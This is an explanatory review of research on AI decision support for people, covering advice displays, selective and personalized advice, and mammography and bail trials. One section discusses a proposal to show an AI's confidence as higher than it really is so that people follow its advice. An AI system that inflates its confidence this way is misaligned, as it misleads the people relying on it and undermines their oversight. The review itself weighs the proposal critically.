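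The 272 participants each made 40 predictions and learned after each one whether they were right. Some worked without the AI and some saw only its answer. Others also saw its overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence or its accuracy for similar individuals. Behzad and colleagues report that showing any information about the AI's performance made participants more accurate than showing none. The AI's accuracy for similar individuals seemed slightly more helpful than its confidence for judging when to trust it.

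The researchers chose cases where those two figures were either both above 80% or both below it. The two displays therefore gave similar warnings, and the comparison is mostly about how to present them. Both figures were misleadingly high for four of the AI's eight wrong predictions, so even a careful reader would have had no warning of those errors.

### Comparing the person's chances with the AI's

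An AI's record on similar cases doesn't show whether the person would do better, so Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built a display with side-by-side estimates of how likely the person and the AI are to be right. Their participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The system estimated each participant's chance of being right using a set of rules that described how that person made decisions. Each participant first judged 20 profiles alone, and the system fitted the rules to their answers. The participant then corrected any rules that did not match their own thinking. For each new profile, the system found similar past cases with known answers and calculated how often the participant's rules would have got them right, giving more weight to the closest cases. If the rules were right on about eight out of ten, the display would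 show the person's chance as about 80%.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups, each judging 20 more profiles. The AI was right on 70% of these.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 72.1% |
| With the AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| With both estimates on screen | 75.8% |
| Person answers first when their estimate is higher | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden when the person's estimate is higher | 75.4% |

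Showing both estimates raised accuracy by 3.8 points over showing only the AI's confidence, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.078). It was clearer when the AI was confident and wrong (*p* = 0.005). Seeing the AI's confidence encourages people to accept these errors, whereas a higher estimate for the person gives them a reason to resist. Only the version that made people answer first was significantly better overall (*p* = 0.027).

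The participants' comments show how compliance can fail. Of the 59 people who saw both estimates, 19 said they followed whichever was higher. Another 15 said they ignored the estimates, and nine consulted them only when disagreeing with the AI. Fourteen doubted that a system could estimate their ability at all. Ma and colleagues had fitted the estimates to each person, which IntegrAI does not do, so doubts about its recommendations would be more justified.

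In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested a simpler comparison, a chart of the participant's and the AI's performance so far. The chart was one of six displays in an experiment on choosing meals for people with diabetes, with 18 participants per display. Everyone answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing the extra display.

Before the extra display, people were poor at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer 46% of the time (94 of 203 cases). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed to the right answer 42% of the time (200 of 481).

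Accuracy rose significantly after people saw the AI's confidence alongside their own (*p* = 0.004). The performance chart had a weaker effect (*p* = 0.092), which Chen and colleagues call borderline in their results but significant in their summary. People saw each display on their third attempt at the same question, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again.

### Possible reasons for the weak effects

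The results of the IntegrAI study suggest that vague descriptions are not the problem. Recommendations without onboarding did better on road images, where most descriptions would fit almost any street, than on exam questions, which had clearer descriptions. The two tasks differ in many other respects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness. Still, vagueness should matter less on a dashboard than in a lesson, because the system does the matching and the person only has to read "use" or "ignore." A vague description may still do harm by giving the person no way to judge whether the advice makes sense, but nobody has tested that.

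There is some indirect evidence for distrust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people who expressed more trust in an AI agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement, and the correlation does not show which caused the other. The finding also concerns trust in the AI itself, whereas a person using IntegrAI's dashboard has to trust the system that comments on the AI.

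On road images, people who had onboarding used the AI much more with recommendations, but people without onboarding did not. That would make sense if the onboarding lessons had given people a reason to believe the recommendations. On exam questions, however, both groups used the AI less with recommendations. Distrust could explain why people do not follow recommendations, but not why the road-image group with onboarding did no better despite using the AI much more. Mozannar suggests in MIT News that people dislike being told what to do. This is conjecture, because the study did not ask participants how they felt about the recommendations.

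Mozannar also suggests that recommendations without training confuse people and disrupt the way they work. The extra six seconds per exam question fit this idea, but people may also take longer because they are thinking more carefully. The amount of information people have to process may matter, but in other experiments a heavier load did not reliably lead to worse decisions. Ma and colleagues' participants found seeing both estimates significantly more complex than seeing the AI's confidence alone, yet they were somewhat more accurate with both. Chen and colleagues calculated an "information load" for each of their displays, which was lowest, at 0.6, for the confidence levels and the performance chart. Asking people for their own feedback had a load of 1.2 and did not improve accuracy, but one of the explanation displays, with a load of at least 1.5, did.

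For the exam questions, Mozannar and colleagues instead suggest that people could already tell from GPT-3.5's explanations when to doubt it. Onboarding and recommendations would then have had little to add. The researchers did not test this by removing the explanations, but one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments makes it plausible. Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time and corrected 27.5% of its errors, compared with 72.5% and 47.5% for those who also saw its explanations.

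Explanations do not always help in this way. On the visual puzzles, people who saw explanations from a language model corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not significant. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, explanations made participants more confident in their answers but not more accurate. A written explanation may be easier to check when the question is about an argument.

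If explanations had made the recommendations redundant, the recommendations should have had no effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell by five points. If that loss is real, it must have another cause, such as confusion or bad advice. Mozannar and colleagues could check for bad advice by calculating how accurate participants would have been if they had followed every recommendation.

A similar calculation suggests that recommendations could have improved accuracy on the road images only slightly. In the tests on stored data, a simulated person who followed all of IntegrAI's rules was right on 82.2% of road images. This is only a rough guide to what real participants could reach, because those tests used different regions and the simulated person made errors at random. But people with onboarding were already right on 82.6%, so recommendations might have added almost nothing. People without onboarding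 were right on 77.2%, so even perfect compliance might have raised their accuracy by only about five points. With 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more.

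## Adapting when and how advice appears

In the IntegrAI study, people saw the AI's answer along with a recommendation on how to treat it. A designer can instead change what people see, for example by hiding the AI's answer in some cases or removing poor options. People then have less to judge, because the system already accounts for when the AI's answer is likely to help.

### Advice only when it should help

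In the United States, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked online participants to estimate this risk from a short description of each defendant. A second model, the advising policy, then compared the participant's estimate with the algorithm's and determined whether to show the algorithm's. Participants could revise their estimate only if they saw the algorithm's.

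Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 estimates that 250 earlier participants had made without help. They labeled each one "advise" if the algorithm's prediction was closer than the participant's to what the defendant actually did, which was true for a third of the estimates.

The main experiment had 1,096 participants, who each judged 50 defendants. An estimate's error is its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. The linear score is one minus the error, and the quadratic score is one minus the squared error. A false positive is a defendant who kept to the terms but received a risk estimate above 30%.

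| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | 53% | 36% |
| On random cases | 0.755 | 0.578 | 39% | 44% |
| On every case | 0.770 | 0.578 | 38% | 42% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 0.622 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.653 | 20% | 38% |

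The results in the last row required knowing the outcomes in advance, so they show the most that better timing could achieve. The learned policy made the right choice about showing advice 74.1% of the time, and its users did significantly better on both scores than people who always saw the algorithm's estimate. Its users also had far fewer false positives but more false negatives. Whether that change in errors is an improvement depends on how one weighs detaining a harmless defendant against releasing a dangerous one.

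Noti and Chen conclude that people with selective advice performed about as well as the algorithm, which had a higher quadratic score (0.80) and a lower linear one (0.60). Giving every defendant the same estimate would also have scored well, because only 30% to 33% violated their terms. An estimate of 30% for everyone would have a quadratic score of about 0.78, and an estimate of zero would have a linear score of at least 0.67, higher than any group's in the table. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the timing of advice matters than that the final estimates were good.

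People also gave selective advice more weight. On average, they moved 81% of the way from their own estimate to the algorithm's, compared with 32% when they saw advice on every case. Among people who saw advice on random cases, those who happened to see it less often also gave it more weight. Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect" and suggest that people get used to constant advice, though they did not isolate the cause.

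In an earlier experiment, clinicians who saw a deferral message may have taken the missing prediction as a sign of health. Asking for an estimate first avoids this problem, because participants here had already answered when no advice appeared. The disadvantage is that people have to work through every case themselves.

### A different form of help for each person

Noti and Chen's policy was the same for everyone. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, developed Modiste, a system that starts with no information about a person and learns which form of help suits them on which cases. The options might be no help, a model's prediction or the opinions of several experts. The more successful of its two versions works as follows:

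1. It finds cases similar to the new one that the person has already answered with each form of help.
2. It calculates how often the person was wrong with each form.
3. It chooses the form with the lowest error rate, after an adjustment that encourages it to try forms it knows little about.
4. It records whether the person's new answer was right.

Trying out forms of help has a cost, because some will make the person's early decisions worse.

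Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 online participants, 30 of whom each labeled 100 animal photographs. The researchers had degraded the photographs so that the model was reliable for some animals and the expert opinions for others. Over the last ten photographs, the version of Modiste used in this task led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed form of help, and fewer than a policy based on what suited most earlier users. However, each group had only five people, so each average came from about 50 decisions.

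The other 50 participants answered 60 exam questions each, with or without answers from a version of GPT-3.5. Most people did better with the model, so Modiste could do no better than always showing the model's answers, although both approaches did better than no help. Modiste learned to hide the model on mathematics questions from some people who were good at mathematics. Personalization is therefore useful when the best form of help differs between people or cases.

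Modiste also needs the correct answer soon after each decision. That is easy to provide in an experiment, but a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

### Rewarding accuracy or learning

Modiste selects help based only on whether it will lead to a correct answer on the current case. Help can also affect later cases, if people learn from it or stop thinking for themselves. Reinforcement learning can account for these effects because it trains a system to choose actions that maximize total reward over time.

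*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) applied that method to a task in which people chose exercises for fictional patients. The system chose among four forms of help, including an explanation with no recommendation and a recommendation shown only if the person asked for it. Its choice depended partly on how uncertain the AI was and on the person's "need for cognition," a personality trait describing how willing someone is to do demanding mental work.

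The researchers recorded the decisions of 142 people who received randomly chosen forms of help. They then used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward likely to follow from each form of help in each situation. They rewarded one set of policies for correct decisions during the task, another for correct answers to questions afterwards, and others for a combination of the two.

These rewards can favor different kinds of help. Suppose a person makes 20 decisions with help and then 20 on their own. If the help is recommendations, they get 17 of the first 20 right and 12 of the second 20. If it is explanations without recommendations, they get 15 right in each set. A system rewarded only for the first 20 decisions will choose recommendations, but one rewarded for all 40 will choose explanations, because they lead to 30 correct decisions instead of 29.

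In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people made significantly more accurate decisions with the policies aimed at accuracy than with the other forms of support. This held for people with both high and low need for cognition, and Buçinca and colleagues also report synergy. People learned more with the policy aimed at learning than with the accuracy policy only in the smaller experiment, and only if they had a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that their data contained too weak a signal about learning, and that none of the four forms of help reliably improved it.

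Giving people more control can also reduce accuracy. People with low need for cognition rarely asked for help when it was available on request, so showing advice only on request may leave them without help they need.

A system that ignores users' learning may gradually make them less able to notice its mistakes. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act call for human oversight of high-stakes systems, on the assumption that a person will reduce errors. According to Harvard SEAS's *AI Recommendations*, a press release about this research, that oversight could fail unless designers plan how the person and the AI interact.

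Noti and Chen found some evidence that selective advice supports learning better than constant advice. With the learned policy, which gave advice selectively, participants' first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's 62% of the time, compared with 58% with constant advice and 52% with none. This share rose during the experiment with the learned policy, and the policy gave less advice as a result. But the first estimates improved only slightly when measured against what defendants actually did.

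People who always saw the algorithm's estimates also began to imitate them. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and these participants almost stopped giving that estimate. People without advice estimated zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who received selective advice continued to estimate zero. Constant advice can therefore remove some of the differences between people and AI that make combining their judgments worthwhile.

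### Advice for people who may not follow it

The best plan may be bad advice for someone who will follow only part of it. Suppose 80% of a doctor's patients recover with the usual treatment. An algorithm finds that 90% would recover with a new drug if the doctor also changed the dose a week later. If the doctor started the drug but forgot or refused to change the dose, only 40% would recover.

Let θ be the chance that the doctor follows each recommendation, independently of the other. The recovery rate is then

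(1 − θ) × 80 + θ × [θ × 90 + (1 − θ) × 40] = 80 − 40θ + 50θ²

If θ is 1, the rate is 90%. If θ is 0.5, it falls to 72.5%, which is worse than if the algorithm had never recommended the drug. The new plan is better than the usual treatment only if θ is above 0.8. Below that level, the algorithm should recommend the usual treatment, even though the new plan would be better if θ were 1.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, develop a general method for this problem. They assume that a person follows the algorithm's policy with probability θ at each step and otherwise returns to their usual practice. Their method finds the recommendations that give the best results for that θ. Because it can always recommend the usual practice, its advice never makes the expected result worse than usual practice if the model is accurate.

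In their example, the usual practice has a value of 0.5 and the best plan 0.55. If the person follows each step only half the time, the plan's value falls to 0.275. The plan is worth recommending only if θ is above 0.95. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

This problem arises because each decision affects the situation in which the next one is made. A person who ignores good advice at random on a single decision only loses its benefit, but in a series of decisions, following the first recommendation and ignoring a later one may leave them in a situation that their usual practice handles badly.

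Grand-Clément and Pauphilet demonstrate their method in simulations, but they also describe field evidence on how people override algorithms. In a 2020 experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, merchants overrode an algorithm's recommendations 71% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.77%. In Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues changed the recommended box size for orders where workers were more than 50% likely to override the algorithm. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

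The calculation requires a good estimate of θ, how often people will follow the advice. If a hospital sets θ too low, doctors who would have followed the better plan will never hear of it. Even if θ is right on average, the hospital may withhold the plan from an unusually careful doctor. It could avoid this by showing both options and warning that the new drug is worth starting only if the doctor will change the dose.

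### Narrowing the options

A system can also prevent people from ignoring its advice by limiting what they can choose. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this in a game about fighting wildfires. The player sees a forest of 100 tiles and puts out one burning tile at a time while the fire spreads to others. An AI scores each possible move from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the player may choose only moves that satisfy

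score + *W* ≥ 1 − ε

*W* is a small random boost that makes the set of allowed moves change smoothly as ε changes. The AI's highest-scored move is always allowed. If ε is 1, the player can choose any move. If ε is 0 and the boost is very small, usually only the highest-scored move remains. With ε at 0.10 and no boost, a player facing moves scored 1.00, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.60 could choose any of the first three.

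Straitouri and colleagues developed an algorithm to find the best value of ε. It tries values across the whole range, discards the parts where players do badly, and searches the rest more closely. They tested it on data from 1,600 online participants who had each played ten games with various values of ε.

At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players earned a total reward 29.65% higher than people without help and 2.31% higher than the AI alone. The reward is essentially the negative of the number of tiles lost to fire, so players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than people without help. The gain over the AI was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). This estimate may be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best setting using the same games, but several other settings also did better than both the AI and people alone.

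Because these players chose among moves that the AI scored almost equally, they did not need to know when to trust it. Their view of the whole forest could help them choose without risking a serious mistake.

The drawback is that a player can't choose a move the AI has wrongly ruled out. That matters little in a game, but a doctor might know that a patient is allergic to every drug on a short list. Letting the doctor open the full list would solve this, but doctors would again have to judge when to overrule the AI, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain would remain. Straitouri and colleagues also used one value of ε for every situation, although people may need more freedom in some than in others.

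### One model to agree and another to correct

People may stop listening to an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose switching between two models to prevent this. They train an aligned model to match people's answers on cases where people are confident, and a complementary model to be right on cases where people are unsure.

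Their method relies on a model of human behavior. A confident person keeps their own answer. An unsure person accepts the AI's answer with probability *r*, which equals the share of confident cases on which the AI agrees with them. On the unsure cases,

accuracy = *r* × (AI's accuracy) + (1 − *r*) × (person's accuracy)

Suppose a person is confident on half of all cases and right on 90% of those. On the other half, the person is right 50% of the time and the AI 80%. If the AI agrees with 70% of the person's confident answers, and the person follows its advice on the unsure half at that same rate, accuracy on the unsure half is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%, and overall accuracy is 80.5%. If an aligned model raises agreement to 95%, accuracy on the unsure half rises to 78.5% and overall accuracy to 84.3%. The gain comes entirely from the person accepting the AI's advice more often, because the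 AI is still right on 80% of the unsure cases.

Amin and colleagues prove that a single model usually has to sacrifice one aim for the other. In practice, a system can't observe how confident the person is, so it shows the prediction of whichever model is more confident.

The test used photographs of five kinds of everyday object and five breeds of dog. The people were simulated from patterns of error and agreement in 4,644 real answers, and were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

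| Model | AI alone | Simulated person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report gains in joint accuracy of up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over the model trained for joint accuracy. These are relative gains, equal to 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points. The switching system was 7.5 points more accurate alone than with the simulated person, so this is augmentation (the pair outperforms the person alone) without synergy (the pair outperforms both the person and the system alone).

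The comparison does not show that agreement caused the improvement. The researchers stopped training early to leave room for people to contribute, and the two models together were then almost 13 points more accurate than the standard one. A single model with 82.6% accuracy might have helped people just as much. The simulation also can't test whether agreement earns trust, because that is one of its assumptions.

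The more serious objection is that an aligned model learns to repeat people's confident mistakes. This does no harm in the simulation, where confident people never change their answers, but real people sometimes do. In the earlier experiment on meals for people with diabetes, many participants gave up a wrong answer after seeing the AI's correct one, and some of them may have felt sure at first. An AI that agreed with them would have denied them the chance to correct the mistake or learn from it.

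### Showing more confidence than the model has

A system can also influence people by changing the confidence score it displays. In 2022, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued that displaying a score higher than the AI's actual confidence can improve people's final decisions.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has a disease, while a well-calibrated AI puts it at 80%. If the person moves 32% of the way toward the AI, as Noti and Chen's participants did with constant advice, their new estimate is 46%, and they still conclude that the patient is probably healthy. If the screen shows 95% instead of 80%, their estimate rises to 50.8% and they conclude the opposite. If the AI's original figure was accurate, that conclusion will be right in 80% of such cases.

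The argument for doing this is that patients benefit from correct decisions, and doctors may misuse accurate numbers. If people regularly give an AI's advice too little weight, an exaggerated figure may leave them with a more accurate view of the case than the true one would. They can also still reject the advice, which the players in Straitouri and colleagues' study could not do.

The argument against exaggerating the AI's confidence is that it gives people false information about the model, which they may use for other decisions. A doctor who orders another test whenever the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong would order one if the screen showed 80% confidence, but not if it showed 95%. The exaggeration would also make people who already give the AI full weight too confident. Users who discover the practice may discount every score, including the accurate ones. People also can't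 properly take responsibility for a decision if they have been misled about the evidence.

Noti and Chen trained the risk algorithm separately from the advising policy so that the algorithm would not learn to give people "biased assessments that aim to affect their decisions." The policy can hide an estimate but never changes it.

Their results also suggest that exaggeration may be unnecessary. If the person in the example weighted the AI's true figure of 80% as heavily as participants weighted selective advice, their estimate would rise from 30% to 70.5%. People might respond less strongly in a hospital, and the cases on which participants saw selective advice were not typical. But designers should test honest ways of getting people to use good advice before they consider showing false numbers.

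## Evidence from clinics and courts

Most people in the experiments described so far were online workers, whose mistakes cost them at most some pay. Radiologists and judges have more training and usually know more about each case, and their mistakes can harm patients and defendants. Several large studies have followed these professionals as they used an AI's output on real cases.

### Dividing patients by the AI's score

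A hospital that already owns a diagnostic AI may be unable to retrain it to defer. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the AI unchanged and learns when to use its answer, based on its confidence score. CoDoC uses each past patient's score, a clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more often right at each level of the score. New patients get the AI's answer if their score falls in a range where the AI does better, and a clinician decides the other cases.

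An invented example with 1,000 past scans shows the calculation.

| AI's score | Scans | AI is right | Clinician is right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 588 (98%) | 570 (95%) | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 255 (85%) | Clinician |
| 0.7 to 1 | 100 | 92 (92%) | 85 (85%) | AI |
| All scans | 1,000 | 890 | 910 | 935 right |

This is the optimal deferral rule when the score is the only information about the case. Two patients with the same score always go to the same decision-maker, even if one has an unusual condition that makes the AI unreliable.

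*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a related system for assessing how far liver scarring has progressed. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. Dividing patients between them cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored cases, using opinions that clinicians had already given. Like most researchers who study learning to defer, they assumed that clinicians do equally well when they know the AI has passed them a case and when most of their cases are difficult. Jabbour and colleagues measured a seven-point fall in accuracy after a deferral message, though it was not statistically significant. The same fall in the middle range of the example would mean 21 fewer correct answers, so the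 rule would get 914 scans right, hardly more than clinicians alone.

Stored cases also lack some outcomes. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that women whose mammograms only the AI finds suspicious have usually had no further tests, so nobody can tell whether the AI was right.

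### Normal tags and safety-net alerts in Germany

Eisemann and colleagues studied a similar division of cases in everyday use. Their study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended breast screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds them suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and may recall the woman for further tests.

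The AI gave each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), and its developers set two thresholds:

- **Normal tag.** Examinations with low scores, about 60% of the total, appeared as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases.
- **Safety net.** For about 1.5% of examinations, those with very high scores, the radiologist first read the mammograms without an alert. If the radiologist judged them unsuspicious, an alert appeared and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the assessment or reject the alert.

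The AI gave no opinion on the remaining examinations. Radiologists therefore saw an alert only when the AI was confident and they had already disagreed with it. They had training in what the tags and alerts meant before using the system.

The 119 radiologists chose whether to use the software that showed the AI's output for each examination. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used the software, and the control group was the other 201,079. The table gives the actual counts and the statistically adjusted estimates.

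| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, actual | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, actual | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, actual | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists with the AI found 17.6% more cancers than those without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about as many women. Before adjustment, the AI group had more recalls and a smaller share of them led to a cancer diagnosis, so the main conclusion depends on the adjustment.

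Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis and adjust the figures because some radiologists unexpectedly used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. The usual software made it easier to share marks with colleagues who did not use the AI, and it could enlarge all four images at once, which the AI software at first could not. As a result, the control group contained more women who were likely to have cancer. A test on stored mammograms could not have revealed this switching.

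In the new analysis, the researchers estimated how likely the radiologists were to use the AI for each examination, based on who the radiologists were and whether the examination had a normal tag. They gave the most weight to examinations where that probability was close to one half. This method cannot correct for influences that nobody recorded. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should show no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. They take this as a sign that no bias remained, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of around 10% is still possible. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

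The safety-net record is useful because it does not depend on the adjustment. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

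Radiologists also overruled normal tags, recalling 1,905 women in the AI group whose examinations had one. Of these women, 20 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations with normal tags, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15.0% lower, with 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did before.

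The study provides weaker evidence about time saved in practice. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with a normal tag and 67 seconds on the others, but unsuspicious mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women with the AI and 0.8 without it, so some women may have had treatment they did not need. The difference in invasive cancers, 5.2 per 1,000 with the AI and 4.8 without it, was not significant.

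### One reader or two in Sweden

Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or a control group between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group had 52,872 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

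Two radiologists read every examination in the control group. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that, in the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations the AI scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it scored as high risk. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the risk score only determined whether a second one did.

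| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. The share of false positives was 1.5% in both groups.

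An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial's main aim was to check that using fewer readers would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This result narrowly meets the trial's standard, but it does not show that the AI prevented interval cancers (*p* = 0.41). The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89.

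Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that radiologists found at screening, was significantly higher with the AI (*p* = 0.031). Most of the increase came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Radiologists might have found many of the additional cancers at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

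The MASAI researchers assigned women at random, so radiologists' choice of software cannot explain the trial's results, though it could explain PRAIM's. The trial shows the effect of the whole arrangement, but not how much came from the AI's help to radiologists and how much from the change in the number of readers. PRAIM included over four times as many women and equipment from five manufacturers, but its results depend on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. MASAI also found a higher detection rate with AI, which makes it less likely that bias alone produced PRAIM's. Neither study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they can show that radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but not that the combination did better than the AI alone.

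### Why a judge's errors are hard to count

Follow-up eventually reveals many of the cancers that radiologists miss, but researchers cannot find out in the same way whether a judge was wrong to set bail.

At an arrested person's first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal record to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Neither the scoring nor the formula applies machine learning to individual cases, so the system is much simpler than the AI models in the screening studies.

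A randomized trial covered cases from June 2017 to December 2019 (MDRC, 2023). Judges had the assessment in half of the hearings and did not have to follow it (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

Researchers count a decision as correct if it fits what the person would do on a signature bond. They can see whether the person would commit a new crime on a signature bond only when the judge grants one. If the judge sets cash bail instead, the person may stay in jail, and someone who pays has money at stake and may behave differently. Researchers can therefore count the signature bonds that end in a new crime, but not the people given cash bail who would have committed no crime on a signature bond.

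Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing its total. On average, both groups contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If fewer of them get signature bonds in one group, more of them must get cash bail:

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in signature bonds with no new crime)

Suppose that each group has 1,000 hearings.

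| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 590 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 145 |
| Cash bail, outcome on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 265 |

With the score, ten more people get unnecessary bail and five fewer commit a new crime on a signature bond. The judge therefore makes five more errors overall, although nobody knows how many of the 250 or 265 bail decisions were unnecessary. (The version published in 2025 prints the equation without the minus sign in one place, but the preprint has it right.)

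The method assumes that the score affects what people do only through the judge's decision, and that seeing the score in one case does not change the judge's decisions in later cases. The same judge decided cases with and without the score, so any lasting influence could hide part of the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce this problem.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the algorithm's accuracy is harder to estimate. The outcome is missing when the algorithm recommends a signature bond for someone who got cash bail, though it is known in the reverse case. The researchers calculate the best and worst results that the missing outcomes would allow, and use the two randomized groups to narrow the range. The range is fairly small because judges set cash bail against the recommendation in fewer than 10% of cases.

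### What the risk score changed

The trial data also show how often judges already agreed with the algorithm.

| Algorithm's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Algorithm signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

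The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had the score and in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 points. About 25% of people in both groups got cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors, measured by new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. An earlier analysis of the trial, Imai, Jiang and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, but it found some signs that the score made judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores.

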